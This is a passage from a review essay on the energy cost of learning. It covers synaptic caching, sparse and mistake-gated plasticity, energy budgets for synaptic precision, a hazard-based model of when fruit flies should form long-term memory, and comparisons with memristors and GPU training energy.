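Li and van Rossum's solution, which they call synaptic caching, resembles making notes in pencil and inking in only the final version. Each weight has two parts:

$$w_i = s_i + l_i$$

Here $s_i$ is a transient part, which decays, and $l_i$ is a persistent part. Each new change goes into the transient part. When the magnitude of any synapse's transient part exceeds a threshold, the neuron consolidates all its synapses by adding their transient parts to their persistent parts and resetting the transient parts to zero.

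Only changes to the persistent part require the full $M_1$ energy. Holding a change in transient form takes $c|s_i|$ at each step, where $c$ is the energy needed to hold it for one step relative to the energy needed to make it permanent. If the weight in the earlier example stayed in transient form until the end, the consolidation energy would be 0.2 instead of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25, the first change of 0.3 would become permanent at once, and reversing part of it later would bring the total to 0.4. The energy used to hold transient changes is additional.

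A low threshold therefore wastes energy on changes that the neuron soon reverses. With a high threshold, the neuron has to hold large transient changes for longer and relearn some of them because they decay before it can consolidate them. The best threshold lies between these extremes and depends on the decay rate and $c$.

If transient changes do not decay, the energy used with the best threshold is approximately

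$$\frac{M_{\text{cache}}}{M_{\min}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{3}(1+cT)}$$

where $T$ is the number of pattern presentations that learning takes. For 1,000 patterns and 1,000 synapses, $T$ is about 32,000. If $c$ is 0.001, the perceptron uses about 8 times the minimum, compared with 56 times without caching. If $c$ is 0.01, it uses about 26 times the minimum, and at a little under 0.05 caching saves nothing. A holding cost that looks tiny at each step can therefore cancel the benefit, because the neuron pays it so many times.

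Li and van Rossum also tested caching in a network of spiking neurons, where it saved 80% of the energy, though they assumed that transient changes neither decayed nor used energy. They also trained a multilayer network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images. Without caching, this network used at least 20 times the minimum energy. The effect of caching ranged from bringing energy use close to the minimum to saving nothing, depending on how quickly transient changes decayed and how much energy it took to maintain them.

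Caching depends on one form of plasticity using much less energy than the other. Li and van Rossum based this assumption on ARM and LTM in flies, and on early and late LTP in mammals. The model therefore assumes that two forms exist rather than predicting it, but it gives a reason why having both is useful. That reason is weaker if ARM takes a lot of energy, and Pavlowsky and colleagues found that massed training makes neurons use more ATP. Nobody has measured the equivalent of $c$.

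The consolidation step resembles synaptic tagging and capture, in which strong stimulation of one synapse leads the cell to make proteins that also stabilise recent changes at others. Li and van Rossum see their model as a new interpretation of this process. But their network saved about as much energy when each synapse consolidated independently as when synapses consolidated together. Tagging is therefore compatible with saving energy, but the need to save energy does not explain why synapses consolidate together.

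The model predicts that enough transient change should trigger consolidation without any other signal, but experiments on flies count against this. Massed training has no rests during which transient changes could decay, so it should reach the threshold at least as easily as spaced training, yet it doesn't produce LTM. The model would need something more to explain this, such as the dopamine rhythm that follows spaced training.

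### Changing fewer synapses

A network can also save energy by leaving most of its weights unchanged. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts every weight. Van Rossum and Pache used it to train networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), one layer of hidden units, and 10 outputs. They stopped training when a network recognised 95% of the digits in a separate set of images, which took at least $10^8$ weight changes. A network with 100 hidden units has about 79,400 connections, so it reaches $10^8$ changes within its first 1,300 images.

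Larger networks learn from slightly fewer images but use more energy, because they have more weights to change. $M_0$ rose roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 0.75, and $M_1$ as that number to the power 0.43. Van Rossum and Pache extrapolated these curves to a macaque's primary visual cortex, which has about 300 billion synapses. If every synapse changed with every example, learning would take about 100,000 times as many changes and about 700 times as much $M_1$ energy as necessary. This is a long extrapolation, because the curves came from networks with 100 to 10,000 hidden units, and 300 billion synapses would correspond to nearly 400 million hidden units. But it shows why a large brain probably can't change all its synapses with every experience.

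They then tried several ways of choosing which weights could change:

| Weights that can change | Energy saved | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new random set for each image | None | Slower learning |
| One random set, fixed throughout | Much of both $M_0$ and $M_1$, though large networks still use more | Lower maximum accuracy; larger networks no longer learn faster |
| All connections into and out of a fixed group of hidden units | More still; energy no longer depends on network size | Larger networks no longer learn faster |
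| Those with the largest proposed changes for each image | Much of $M_0$, little of $M_1$ | Slightly more errors on new images for the same training error |

Of the fixed choices, training a fixed group of hidden units saves the most energy, because every unit with trainable inputs also has trainable outputs. In effect, a small network learns inside a larger one that stays the same. The best group size was about 60 units for $M_0$ and 100 for $M_1$.

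Van Rossum and Pache call choosing the largest changes competitive plasticity. How much energy it saves depends heavily on whether $M_0$ or $M_1$ is the right measure of energy use. Making fewer but larger changes lowers $M_0$ directly, but it lowers $M_1$ only if it stops weights from moving back and forth. A weight that would have moved steadily in one direction anyway still travels the same total distance.

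In a network of 100 hidden units trained for 30 passes through the data, competition barely affected the accuracy the network could reach, whereas fixing the set of trainable weights lowered it. With competition, only about 1% of synapses changed with each image, but different images changed different synapses. Over all of training, the changes were spread about as widely as if 60% of the synapses had shared them equally, so the network could still use most of its connections to store what it learned.

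Van Rossum and Pache also combined these methods with caching. With a high caching threshold, $M_0$ was almost independent of network size, but only because they did not count transient changes in that measure. To get the same result for $M_1$, they also had to restrict learning to a fixed group of hidden units.

Some evidence from real brains fits these rules. During motor learning, plasticity seems to occur only on certain branches of a neuron, and experimenters can't induce late LTP twice in quick succession. But van Rossum and Pache say that these observations inspired their study, so they can't count as successful predictions. A better test, from Pache and van Rossum's review, is to block plasticity at one synapse. If synapses compete to change, another should change instead. They report some signs of such competition, though its mechanism and general rules are unknown. Even clear evidence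 of competition might have an explanation other than saving energy, since changing few synapses also protects old memories from new ones.

The review also describes a rule that skips images the network has never got wrong. Standard training keeps adjusting the weights after correct answers, to make those answers more definite. The new rule still trains on images that the network once got wrong but now gets right, because learning from current errors alone made the network poor at recognising new images. The rule used 2.2 times less energy than standard training on MNIST and 8.4 times less on a similar collection with four times as many images, because a larger collection contains more images to skip.

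Pache and van Rossum point to evidence that people learn more from feedback on errors than on correct answers. They suggest that the hippocampus preferentially stores whatever conflicts with what an animal already knows. One detail of the maze experiment by Xue and colleagues fits this idea. After the researchers blocked the familiar route, the hippocampus used very little glucose as the mice first ran down the corridor to the block. It used much more as they returned through the same corridor, having discovered their mistake. The extra glucose may not have gone into changing synapses, however.

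### Inferring a budget from noise

*Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (Malkin, O'Donnell and Houghton, February 2026) examines how much energy a synapse uses to be reliable. This is energy for running a synapse, whereas $M_0$ and $M_1$ measure the energy used to change it.

Synapses are noisy because they release transmitter in packets, and each packet may or may not go out when a spike arrives. If a connection has $n$ release sites, each releases a packet with probability $p$, and each packet produces a response of size $q$, then the mean response $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ are

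$$\mu = npq, \qquad \sigma^2 = np(1-p)q^2$$

A synapse can keep the same mean with less noise by having more sites or a higher release probability, along with smaller responses to each packet. Both take energy. A high release probability requires more calcium, which the cell then has to pump out, and more sites need more maintenance. Malkin and colleagues compared several possible costs and settled on

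$$E = 0.95\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/4} + 0.05\,n$$

in arbitrary units. If each synapse is as reliable as its energy budget allows, this leads to

$$E = \kappa\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/5}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. Doubling the budget would then reduce the variance 32-fold at the same mean.

The researchers applied this formula to 95 synapses in five published sets of recordings from the visual cortex and hippocampus, made before and after plasticity. For most synapses the inferred budget rose, and it tended to rise more when the mean response had changed more. They described the increase with the equation

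$$E_1^{5/2} = E_0^{5/2} + m\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0} + k$$

where 0 and 1 mark the values before and after plasticity, and $m$ and $k$ are numbers fitted to the data. To test it, they left out one synapse at a time, fitted the equation to the others, and predicted the variance of the missing one after plasticity. These predictions were better than those of two simpler models, one in which the budget stayed the same and one in which the variance changed in proportion to the mean.

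The weakness of the study is that nobody measured any energy. Since $E^{5/2}$ is proportional to $\mu/\sigma$, the equation can do without energy altogether:

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1} = \frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0} + a\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0} + b$$

In this form, the finding is that synapses become more reliable when they change more. The predictions would be just as accurate if reliability required no energy. The two simpler models used for comparison had no fitted parameters, so a fairer comparison would have been with a model that also had two fitted parameters but did not include energy.

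Malkin and colleagues also report that synapses use close to the minimum energy for their reliability. For the energy cost they chose, part of this result is true by construction. They calculate an energy budget from the measured variance and then use it to predict the variance, and their appendix shows that this always returns the measured value. Matching $n$, $p$ and $q$ separately is a better test, and the model did this well only when calcium pumping made up about 70% or more of the energy cost.

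Another problem concerns the budgets after plasticity. To keep the later variance for the test, the researchers fitted their equation to budgets calculated from $n$ and $p$. But for the 61 visual cortex synapses, an earlier analysis had fixed $n$ at 5.5. With $n$ fixed, the formulas for the mean and variance imply that

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\mu^2}{n\sigma^2}$$

so those budgets already reflect the variance. Leaving out one synapse at a time still makes each prediction a genuine one, but the budgets are not independent evidence about energy.

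The recordings are also too short to show much about lasting memory. The longest ran for 80 minutes, well short of the late phase of LTP, and in two of the five sets the change faded within about six minutes.

A 2025 doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, *energy efficient plasticity in probabilistic synapses*, offers a second interpretation of the same pattern. Each learning event provides evidence about how strong a synapse should be, so more learning should reduce uncertainty about that strength and therefore make the synapse less noisy. The thesis leaves open whether the true cost of reliability is physical or statistical.

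Reducing a synapse's energy supply would help settle the question. Malkin and colleagues' formula predicts that a 10% cut in the energy budget would raise the variance of the synapse's response by about 70% if the mean stayed the same. Padamsey and colleagues found noisier neurons in underfed mice, which is broadly consistent with this prediction. But the mice's AMPA receptors let through less current, whereas the model predicts that a synapse short of energy will release fewer packets of neurotransmitter and respond more strongly to each. The comparison isn't exact, because the model holds the mean response constant and the mice's synapses had become weaker overall.

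### Saving energy without sensing a reserve

A network that follows one of these rules saves the same amount of energy whether its supply is plentiful or about to run out. The change in a weight depends only on the current weights and the example, $\Delta w = f(w, x)$. In an animal that senses its energy reserve, the change would also depend on some sign of that reserve, $R$, so that $\Delta w = f(w, x, R)$. The starving flies that stop forming LTM appear to adjust their learning in this way. Pache and van Rossum note that they considered only fixed strategies, whereas animals cut back on energy-intensive, persistent plasticity when energy is scarce.

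These models do little to support the metabolic argument about minds, which needs learning to depend on the energy reserve. A limit on power, the rate of energy use, would not make learning depend on the reserve either, because a well-fed animal would reach that limit too. In the conference abstract *Brainpower*, Ungureanu and van Rossum (2020) point out that the brain, unlike many other tissues, can't store energy, so its power use may matter more than the total energy it uses. They suggest that this could explain why a synapse needs a pause before it can strengthen again, and why synapses compete.

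*Metaboplasticity* (2025) comes closer by simulating cells whose energy state affects how much their synapses can strengthen. Over 30 seconds, the weights of energy-poor cells stayed near their starting values, while energy-rich cells fired more than 6.25 times a second and their average weight rose to about 0.215. The simulation can't confirm that an energy shortage limits learning in real cells, because that limit follows from constraints its designers built in. It also treats energy mainly as a fuel, so a cell short of energy can strengthen its synapses less without detecting the shortage.

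Synaptic caching would be easy to adapt to hunger. With a fixed threshold, a starving fly would consolidate a memory after the same lessons as a fed one. If the threshold rose as the energy reserve fell, the fly would still form transient memories but make fewer of them permanent, much as real flies do. Li and van Rossum found that the threshold can trade speed of learning against energy, so hunger could plausibly adjust it. But adding this adjustment to the model would only reproduce the flies' behaviour. To explain it, a model would have to show that raising the threshold helps a hungry animal survive, which requires a reserve that can run out.

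## When is a lasting memory worth its cost to survival?

Jiang and colleagues built a model in which a fly has an energy reserve that can run out and faces a danger that memory helps it avoid. Their simulated flies can form long-term memory (LTM), which lasts but uses energy, or anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM), which fades but which the model treats as free. The better choice is the one that lets the flies live longer.

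### A memory's price in risk

The model measures danger by hazard, the chance that a living fly dies within the next day. Life insurers originally developed the method to estimate when their customers would die. For a fly with energy reserve $M$, which runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), the hazard from starvation is

$$h(M) = e^{-3.9M}$$

Jiang and colleagues chose the number 3.9 so that a fly with a full reserve would live for about 50 days, the lifespan of a well-fed laboratory fly. A fly with an empty reserve is certain to die that day.

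If forming a memory uses 0.1 of a full reserve, the daily hazard rises from about 0.02 to 0.03 for a fly with a full reserve, and from about 0.14 to 0.21 for a fly with a half-full one. Both increase by almost half, but the extra risk is seven times as large for the fly with the half-full reserve.

The memory's benefit does not grow in the same way. If the memory lets a fly avoid a predator that would otherwise add about 0.05 to its daily hazard, forming the memory lowers the full fly's total hazard from 0.07 to 0.03 but raises the half-full fly's from 0.19 to 0.21. The half-full fly would therefore be safer without the memory.

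### Why a hungry fly should care less about next week

Models of learning from reward and punishment usually include a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designer normally picks this number. The hazard model discounts the future without an extra number, because a fly benefits from avoiding a danger next week only if it is still alive then.

With a constant hazard $h$, the chance of surviving $t$ days is $(1-h)^t$, so the discount factor is $1-h$. If a single extra danger of size $s$ arrives after $t$ days, it shortens the fly's expected life by

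$$\Delta l = \frac{s\,(1-h)^{t+1}}{h}$$

For $h = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$, the fly loses 0.45 days if the danger comes today and 0.16 days if it comes in ten days. Raising $h$ to 0.2 reduces these losses to 0.20 and 0.02 days, because a fly that is already likely to die has less expected life to lose, especially from a distant danger.

On the model's starvation curve, a fly that stays full has an 82% chance of surviving ten days, and one that stays half full has a 22% chance. Hunger therefore reduces the expected benefit of LTM more than that of ARM, because LTM's advantage comes mostly after ARM has faded.

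Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, also found that a learner should invest less when it discounts the future more. Their learner receives a reward that rises with its performance $P$ and pays $\beta\mu^2$ for learning at rate $\mu$. For a single artificial neuron with discount factor $\gamma$ and time $T-t$ remaining, the best rate is approximately

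$$\mu \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\frac{(dP/dw)^2}{\frac{1}{T-t}-\frac{1}{2}\ln\gamma}$$

where $dP/dw$ is how much performance improves as the weight changes. Putting the two models together gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With ten days remaining, the half-full fly's discount factor of 0.86 gives a learning rate about 38% lower than the full fly's 0.98. But Njaradi and colleagues' learner has no reserve and can't die, so hunger could affect it only if someone changed $\gamma$ or $\beta$ by hand. They know of no experiments that systematically test their theory.

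### Ten thousand flies and a dangerous smell

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a fly meets the same odour every day and either approaches or avoids it. Approaching carries an additional risk of death, called the stimulus hazard. The fly's brain is modelled as a highly simplified mushroom body, in which Kenyon cells drive one set of output neurons for approach and another for avoidance. Because of random noise, even a well-trained fly sometimes approaches the odour.

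After a bad outcome, the model weakens the connections that favour approach. *Energy efficient reinforcement learning as a matter of life and death* (Jiang et al., 2022) had shown, using an early version of the model, that this takes less energy than strengthening the connections for avoidance. A change stored as LTM is permanent, while one stored as ARM keeps only 34% of its strength from one day to the next.

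With a stimulus hazard of 0.2 and reserves that started half full, 10,000 flies that used only ARM lived for an average of 5.6 days. They kept forgetting, so they never avoided the odour more than 70% of the time. Flies that used only LTM avoided it almost perfectly after about four days, but they lived for only 4.4 days if the energy used was proportional to the size of the synaptic change ($M_1$), and 2.4 days if every learning event used the same amount ($M_0$). Under $M_0$, each event uses 0.1 of a full reserve however little the fly learns, so five events empty a half-full reserve.

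Under $M_1$, flies with larger energy reserves did better with LTM than with ARM, and LTM became worthwhile at smaller reserves as the danger increased. Under $M_0$, with a stimulus hazard of 0.1, flies that always used LTM died sooner than flies that learned nothing, whatever their starting reserve. The case for LTM therefore depends on whether small changes to a synapse use less energy than large ones.

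### When to switch

A fly could do better by choosing between LTM and ARM each time it learns. Jiang and colleagues first let flies use LTM whenever their energy reserve was above a threshold, and ARM otherwise. Under $M_1$, flies with a well-chosen threshold lived longer than flies that used only one kind of memory. Under $M_0$, the threshold helped only when the danger was large.

A threshold on the reserve alone still lets a well-fed fly spend energy on lessons that teach it almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues therefore added the prediction error, $\Delta R$, which is the difference between what happened and what the fly expected from its recent experience. The fly forms LTM when

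$$c_M M + c_R\,\Delta R > 1$$

Under $M_1$, the flies lived longest on average with $c_M = 1.01$ and $c_R = 1.76$. With these values, if nothing surprising happens, a fly forms LTM only if its reserve is at least 99% full. The simulated flies initially expect no harm, so their first encounter with a stimulus hazard of 0.2 produces a prediction error of 0.2, which lowers the required reserve to 64%. Under $M_0$, every change uses the same energy, so making a few large changes is better, and the best values were $c_M = 0.97$ and $c_R = 2.35$. Even a fly with a full reserve needs some surprise to form LTM with these values, but after an error of 0.2 it needs a reserve of only 55%.

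Flies using this rule outlived those that used only ARM or only LTM at every level of danger tested. A single pair of values worked almost as well as values tuned separately to each danger, which matters because a real fly can't know in advance how dangerous its surroundings will be. The rule also worked when approaching the odour was only sometimes dangerous, and when flies gained or lost a fixed amount of energy each day.

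The exact form of the rule matters less. Simulated flies did equally well if they formed long-term memories when either the energy reserve or the error passed its own threshold, or only when both did. Evidence that hunger and surprise both affect memory in real flies would therefore support the idea that memory formation depends on both, but it wouldn't show how the brain combines them.

### How much the assumptions matter

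The hazard curve is an assumption. Jiang and colleagues know of no experiment that has measured it, though they think one would be straightforward. Their conclusion that hungry flies should avoid long-term memory follows largely from the shape of the curve, which becomes steeper as the reserve falls. The simulations also estimate how low the reserve should be before flies switch away from long-term memory, and how that threshold should depend on danger.

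The size of a full reserve also matters. Jiang and colleagues put it at about 10 joules in their April 2024 preprint, but at about 1 joule in the version published that October. Both versions set the $M_0$ cost at 0.1 of a full reserve. With the preprint's figure, that would be 1 joule, ten times the roughly 100 millijoules (mJ) that the same group had estimated for a memory. The published figure matches that estimate. It is also far more plausible, because a fly that uses 7 microwatts could live on 10 joules for over 16 days.

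Girard and colleagues assumed a starting reserve of 0.6 joules and a much steeper hazard, $e^{-20E}$ per hour, with $E$ in joules. The table shows how a 100 mJ memory would change the daily hazard under each set of assumptions, if the reserve then stayed constant for a day.

| Full reserve | Hazard curve | Fly starting full | Fly starting half full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 J | Jiang and colleagues | 0.020 → 0.021 | 0.142 → 0.148 |
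| 1 J | Jiang and colleagues | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.21 |
| 0.6 J | Jiang and colleagues | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.27 |
| 0.6 J | Girard and colleagues | 0.0001 → 0.001 | 0.06 → 0.36 |

Correcting the reserve does not change the simulated lifetimes, since the model works in fractions of a reserve, but it does affect whether those fractions are realistic for a fly. If a full reserve held 10 joules, a 100 mJ memory would use only 1% of it, and even a fly with half its reserve left would have little reason to give up the memory. On Girard and colleagues' curve, a well-fed fly can form the memory at almost no risk, while a fly with half its reserve faces a sixfold increase in hazard.

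The basic simulations also leave out eating and ordinary energy use, so a fly's reserve changes only when it forms LTM. A real fly uses about 0.6 joules a day and would empty a 1-joule reserve in less than two days without food, unless it slowed its metabolism. A simulated fly's reserve can stay half full for weeks. The simulated fly also can't replace the energy it uses to form a memory, whereas real, well-fed flies eat extra sugar within hours of spaced training. In the more realistic simulations, which include a daily energy gain or loss, flies that gained energy lived longer with LTM than with ARM, but LTM only hastened death in flies that lost energy quickly.

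Assuming that ARM uses no energy probably overstates its advantage, since Pavlowsky and colleagues found that massed training raises energy use in mushroom body neurons. If ARM used 1 mJ, it would hardly matter. But ARM fades and the fly has to keep renewing it, so if each renewal took a fifth as much energy as forming an LTM, five renewals would use as much as one LTM. The claim that learning with ARM is always better than not learning would then fail for a fly close to starvation.

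The model also assumes that a fly stores each lesson as either ARM or LTM. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?*, a 2025 review, describes this assumption as debated. In its favour, mutants that can't form LTM remember less the more spaced training they get, as if the training erased their ARM without replacing it. But experiments that Okray and Waddell describe suggest that fed flies keep an ARM-like aversion alongside LTM after spaced training. If flies can hold both at once, LTM adds to ARM rather than replacing it, and a starving fly loses less by not forming LTM.

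Jiang and colleagues judge each strategy by average lifespan, but evolution favours flies that leave more offspring. They point out that a population might do better if lifespans varied widely, because some flies would then survive a famine.

### Real hungry flies

The model matches the main result of Plaçais and Preat, whose starving flies formed ARM after training that normally produces LTM. It fits the results for mildly hungry flies less well. A fly that starts with a 1-joule reserve and uses 7 microwatts would have about 70% left after 12 hours without food and 47% after 21 hours. Under the best rule for $M_1$, a fly with a full reserve should form LTM after any harmful lesson, but only if the prediction error is above about 0.17 after a 12-hour fast, or 0.30 after a 21-hour fast. Yet in Hirano and Saitoe's experiments, a single lesson produced LTM in mildly hungry flies but not in fed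 ones.

The model could account for this if hungry flies met more danger while searching for food, since greater danger makes LTM worthwhile at a lower reserve. But every simulated fly meets the odour at the same fixed intervals, however hungry it is. All the flies also start out expecting no danger, whereas Shen et al. (2025) partly attribute differences in how cautiously animals explore to how much hazard they expect beforehand.

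Real flies also seem to respond to their last meal more than to their total reserve. This is less of a problem for the model than it seems, because LTM is much more worthwhile for a fly that is gaining energy than for one that is losing it, so a recent meal helps indicate whether the fly can spare the energy for the memory. A fly that used its last meal as a sign of future food might do better than one that relied on a perfect measure of its fat.

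The model fails more clearly on memories of food. Jiang and colleagues simulated an odour that led flies to a meal worth half a full reserve. When the odour came every two days, flies lived longer with LTM than with a fading memory, especially if they had large reserves. Real flies, however, normally form this kind of LTM only if they were hungry before training. In the preprint, where the meal was worth only 0.05 of a reserve, LTM was never better than the fading memory. Jiang and colleagues suggest that LTM may use other scarce resources or do some other harm. Food may also be easier to find where well-fed flies live, so that remembering one source is worth less to them. In the simulation, how full a fly is is unrelated to how much food is around.

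### Experiments that could prove the model wrong

Researchers could start by measuring the hazard curve, which shows how the risk of death changes as the energy reserve falls. Menon and Varghese (2026) used most of the necessary methods in *Moderate nutritional stress reprogrammes insulin responses to drive enhanced starvation tolerance*. They gave male flies water but no food, counted deaths every two hours, and measured fat and glycogen in similar flies after 0, 16 and 28 hours. Measuring the reserve at more time points would show the curve. Measuring the fat and glycogen left in flies that had starved to death, as described in *Dual Lipolytic Control of Body Fat Storage and Mobilization in Drosophila*, would show how much of the reserve a fly can use.

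One curve may not fit every fly. Menon and Varghese found that flies accustomed to going 18 hours a day without food survived starvation longer and were less active, so a given reserve may last them longer. *Effects of Starvation on the Levels of Triglycerides* reports that males starved to death sooner than females at all three ages tested. The kind of fuel also matters. According to *The Drosophila foraging Gene Mediates Adult Plasticity and Gene–Environment Interactions*, resistance to starvation in several sets of fly lines correlated with fat content but not with glycogen. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, however, muscle glycogen affected memory. The store that keeps a fly alive may therefore differ from the one that influences its learning, and the model has only one store.

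A second experiment could separate the effect of the reserve's size from that of the time since the last meal. *Enhanced Sleep Is an Evolutionarily Adaptive Response to Starvation Stress in Drosophila* describes three groups of flies bred to resist starvation, all of which carried more fat than their controls. After the same 21-hour fast, these flies should have more energy left, so if the reserve controls the switch, they should still form LTM after spaced training. If they stop forming it after the same number of hours as ordinary flies, the reserve is not controlling the switch. These flies also sleep more, which could affect memory, so researchers would have to allow for that.

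The model also predicts that a worse or more surprising danger makes LTM worthwhile at a lower reserve. To test this, experimenters could train flies with weak or strong shocks after fasts of different lengths and use cycloheximide to check which memories require new protein. Nobody knows what risk of death a fly associates with a 60-volt shock, so the experiment could test only the direction of the effect. If flies stop forming LTM after the same length of fast regardless of shock strength, the part of the rule that depends on prediction error is probably wrong.

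The most direct test would use an odour that stays dangerous after training. When Plaçais and Preat forced starving flies to form LTM, the odour the flies remembered never threatened them again, so the memory could only do harm. Experimenters could force some flies to form LTM and others to form ARM, then expose both groups every day to an odour that leads to injury if they approach it. All the flies would get water, but the amount of food would vary. If the model is right, the flies with LTM will live longer when food is plentiful and die sooner when it is scarce. If they live longer even when food is scarce, shutting down LTM does not help starving flies survive in conditions where a memory of danger matters.

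## Is learning free for a machine?

In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, a fly that spends too much energy on memories dies, but the computer running the simulation keeps running on wall power. People who conclude that machines learn for free may mean that changing a stored number uses no energy, which is false. They may mean that the machine does not draw on an energy store it has to refill, which is true of most machines. Or they may mean that energy use never affects whether or what the machine learns, which is usually true, though engineers have built exceptions.

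### Why a fly is hard to compare with a disk

Girard and colleagues compared the fly's memory with a solid-state drive, the usual long-term storage in a personal computer. Their example writes up to 3 gigabytes a second and draws about 10 watts, so each bit takes

$$\frac{10\ \text{W}}{(3\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes/s})\times(8\ \text{bits/byte})}\approx 0.42\ \text{nJ}$$

They round this to 0.5 nJ. Their estimate for the fly, about 10 mJ per bit, is about 24 million times higher. The small memories next to a processor use only picojoules per bit, less than the drive.

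These figures overstate the drive's advantage. The fly's figure depends on a guess that it stores 10 bits. The drive's figure applies only when it writes large amounts of data at full speed, and Girard and colleagues acknowledge that computers are optimised for large chunks. A drive typically writes at least 4 kilobytes at a time, so storing 10 bits on their own would take about 14 microjoules (µJ). The 110 mJ that a fly seems to lose is about 8,000 times as much, which is still a wide gap but 3,000 times narrower than the original one.

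A drive records bits that another device has already computed, whereas a fly has to discover which smell predicts a shock and change its synapses so that it later avoids that smell. The 110 mJ also includes the energy for anything else the fly's body did differently after training.

A machine that learns from its own sensors makes a fairer comparison. In *Intermittent Learning*, Lee, Islam and colleagues (2019) built a small vibration sensor that learned to tell gentle from abrupt shaking. Learning from one example took 5.4 mJ, and the sensor needed about 100 examples to reach 83–84% accuracy. That is about 540 mJ, five times what the fly used, excluding the energy for sensing. The sensor had a slow microcontroller and a different task, so this doesn't show that flies learn more efficiently than machines. But depending on what one counts, the fly uses either 24 million times as much energy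 as the machine or a fifth as much, so energy per bit is a poor basis for comparison.

### Writing to an artificial synapse

Designers of neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of the brain, try to save energy by storing each weight in the component that computes with it. One such component is the memristor, whose electrical conductance represents the weight and keeps its value without power. A voltage pulse changes the conductance.

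In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) trained arrays of up to 8,064 memristors to distinguish four species of bear. An ordinary network first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers. In one set of experiments, each pulse to a memristor used 35 picojoules (pJ) on average, and all the pulses in a training run used 251 microjoules in total. The usual method, which repeatedly pulses and checks a memristor until it reaches a target, would use an estimated 387 pJ per update, about 11 times as much. The paper's headline saving of 460-fold assumes a newer memristor that would use 0.84 pJ per pulse.

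Girard and colleagues estimated that an hour of phosphorylation at one changing fly synapse takes about 9 pJ. A single 35 pJ pulse in the memristor uses about four times as much. If these molecular estimates are right, a biological synapse takes less energy to change than this memristor, and the fly looks wasteful only when one counts the whole animal's energy use. Newer devices may take less energy than the synapse. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that one type of ferroelectric diode takes less than 0.05 pJ to write a bit.

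*An Emerging NVM-Based On-Chip Training Architecture with Non-Ideality Mitigation* (2026) compares four memory devices and concludes that writing can dominate the energy used in training on these chips. Renaudineau and colleagues used about 21 mJ to read the weights, far more than the 251 µJ for the pulses, but only because their laboratory equipment read slowly. They estimate that an efficient chip would need 13 µJ for all the calculations in the run.

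Training with more updates can sometimes use less of this energy. *Energy-convergence trade off for the training of neural networks on bio-inspired hardware* (2025) reports that shorter pulses required more training steps but used far less energy in total, with no loss of final accuracy on MNIST. Van Rossum and Pache's $M_0$, which simply counts updates, would wrongly rank the longer pulses as using less energy.

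Each write also adds wear to the device. Renaudineau and colleagues gave four memristors 1.5 million pulses each, resetting them after every 5,000, and the memristors still responded as learning requires. A training run needed about 1,000 pulses per device or fewer, so the same array could handle about 1,500 runs. But a chip that changed every weight once a second would reach 1.5 million pulses in 17 days. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) reports a measured limit of up to 100 million cycles for one phase-change memory, which would last about three years at the same rate. Katti and colleagues put the endurance of the ferroelectric diode above a billion cycles. Magnetic memories also have excellent endurance, according to *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026), but their high resistance is only two or three times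 their low resistance, which leaves little room for intermediate weights.

Engineers respond to these limits in two ways. Renaudineau and colleagues skipped any update whose calculated size fell below a threshold, to save energy and reduce wear. The energy and wear involved in writing thus affected what the network learned, but through a threshold the researchers had chosen, and the array did not write more sparingly as it aged. More often, engineers avoid learning on the chip altogether. Katti and colleagues explain that most neuromorphic processors run networks that engineers have trained on conventional hardware and then copied to the chip.

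### Useful and useless updates

On conventional hardware, the number of operations in a training step depends on the size of the network and the number of examples. For a layer with $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs that processes $B$ examples together, the main calculation takes

$$N = B \times I \times O$$

multiplications. Schubert, Kasper and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers*, use counts of this kind to predict how much energy a layer will need. Nothing in the formula reflects whether an update will improve the network. A change that corrects a lasting mistake takes as many operations as one that the next example reverses. Weights that contribute nothing don't save anything either, as Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural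 Constraints*, point out, because the processor includes them in the calculation anyway.

The same number of operations can still use different amounts of energy. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had a graphics processor multiply matrices of 16,384 rows and columns. It drew about 239 watts when every entry in a matrix was the same and 398 watts when the entries were random. From the speeds they report, each matrix multiplication used about 108 joules in the first case and 188 in the second. Transistors use extra energy when their inputs change, and random numbers change more bits from one step to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites later measurements in which power varied by almost 40% depending on the numbers, while the running time stayed the same. A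 useless update can therefore use more energy than a useful one if its numbers are more varied.

A programmer can avoid the waste by skipping some updates. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, report that skipping updates on examples a network has never got wrong cuts the number of updates by 50% to 80%. The network still has to process every example to check for mistakes, and it usually has to process more examples in total, so electricity use would fall by less than the number of updates. The rule also reduces how much a learner must store for later practice. In their tests, the number of different examples used for updates grew roughly as the square root of the size of the collection, so a collection four times as large required only about twice the storage.

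The company or laboratory that runs the training pays for the electricity. It may choose a smaller model or stop early if the bill is too high, so energy affects how much models learn, but only through people's decisions. The model has no energy reserve of its own to use up. If the power fails, the operators can reload the last saved copy, and the model loses only what it had learned since that copy was saved.

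### Sensors that wait for energy

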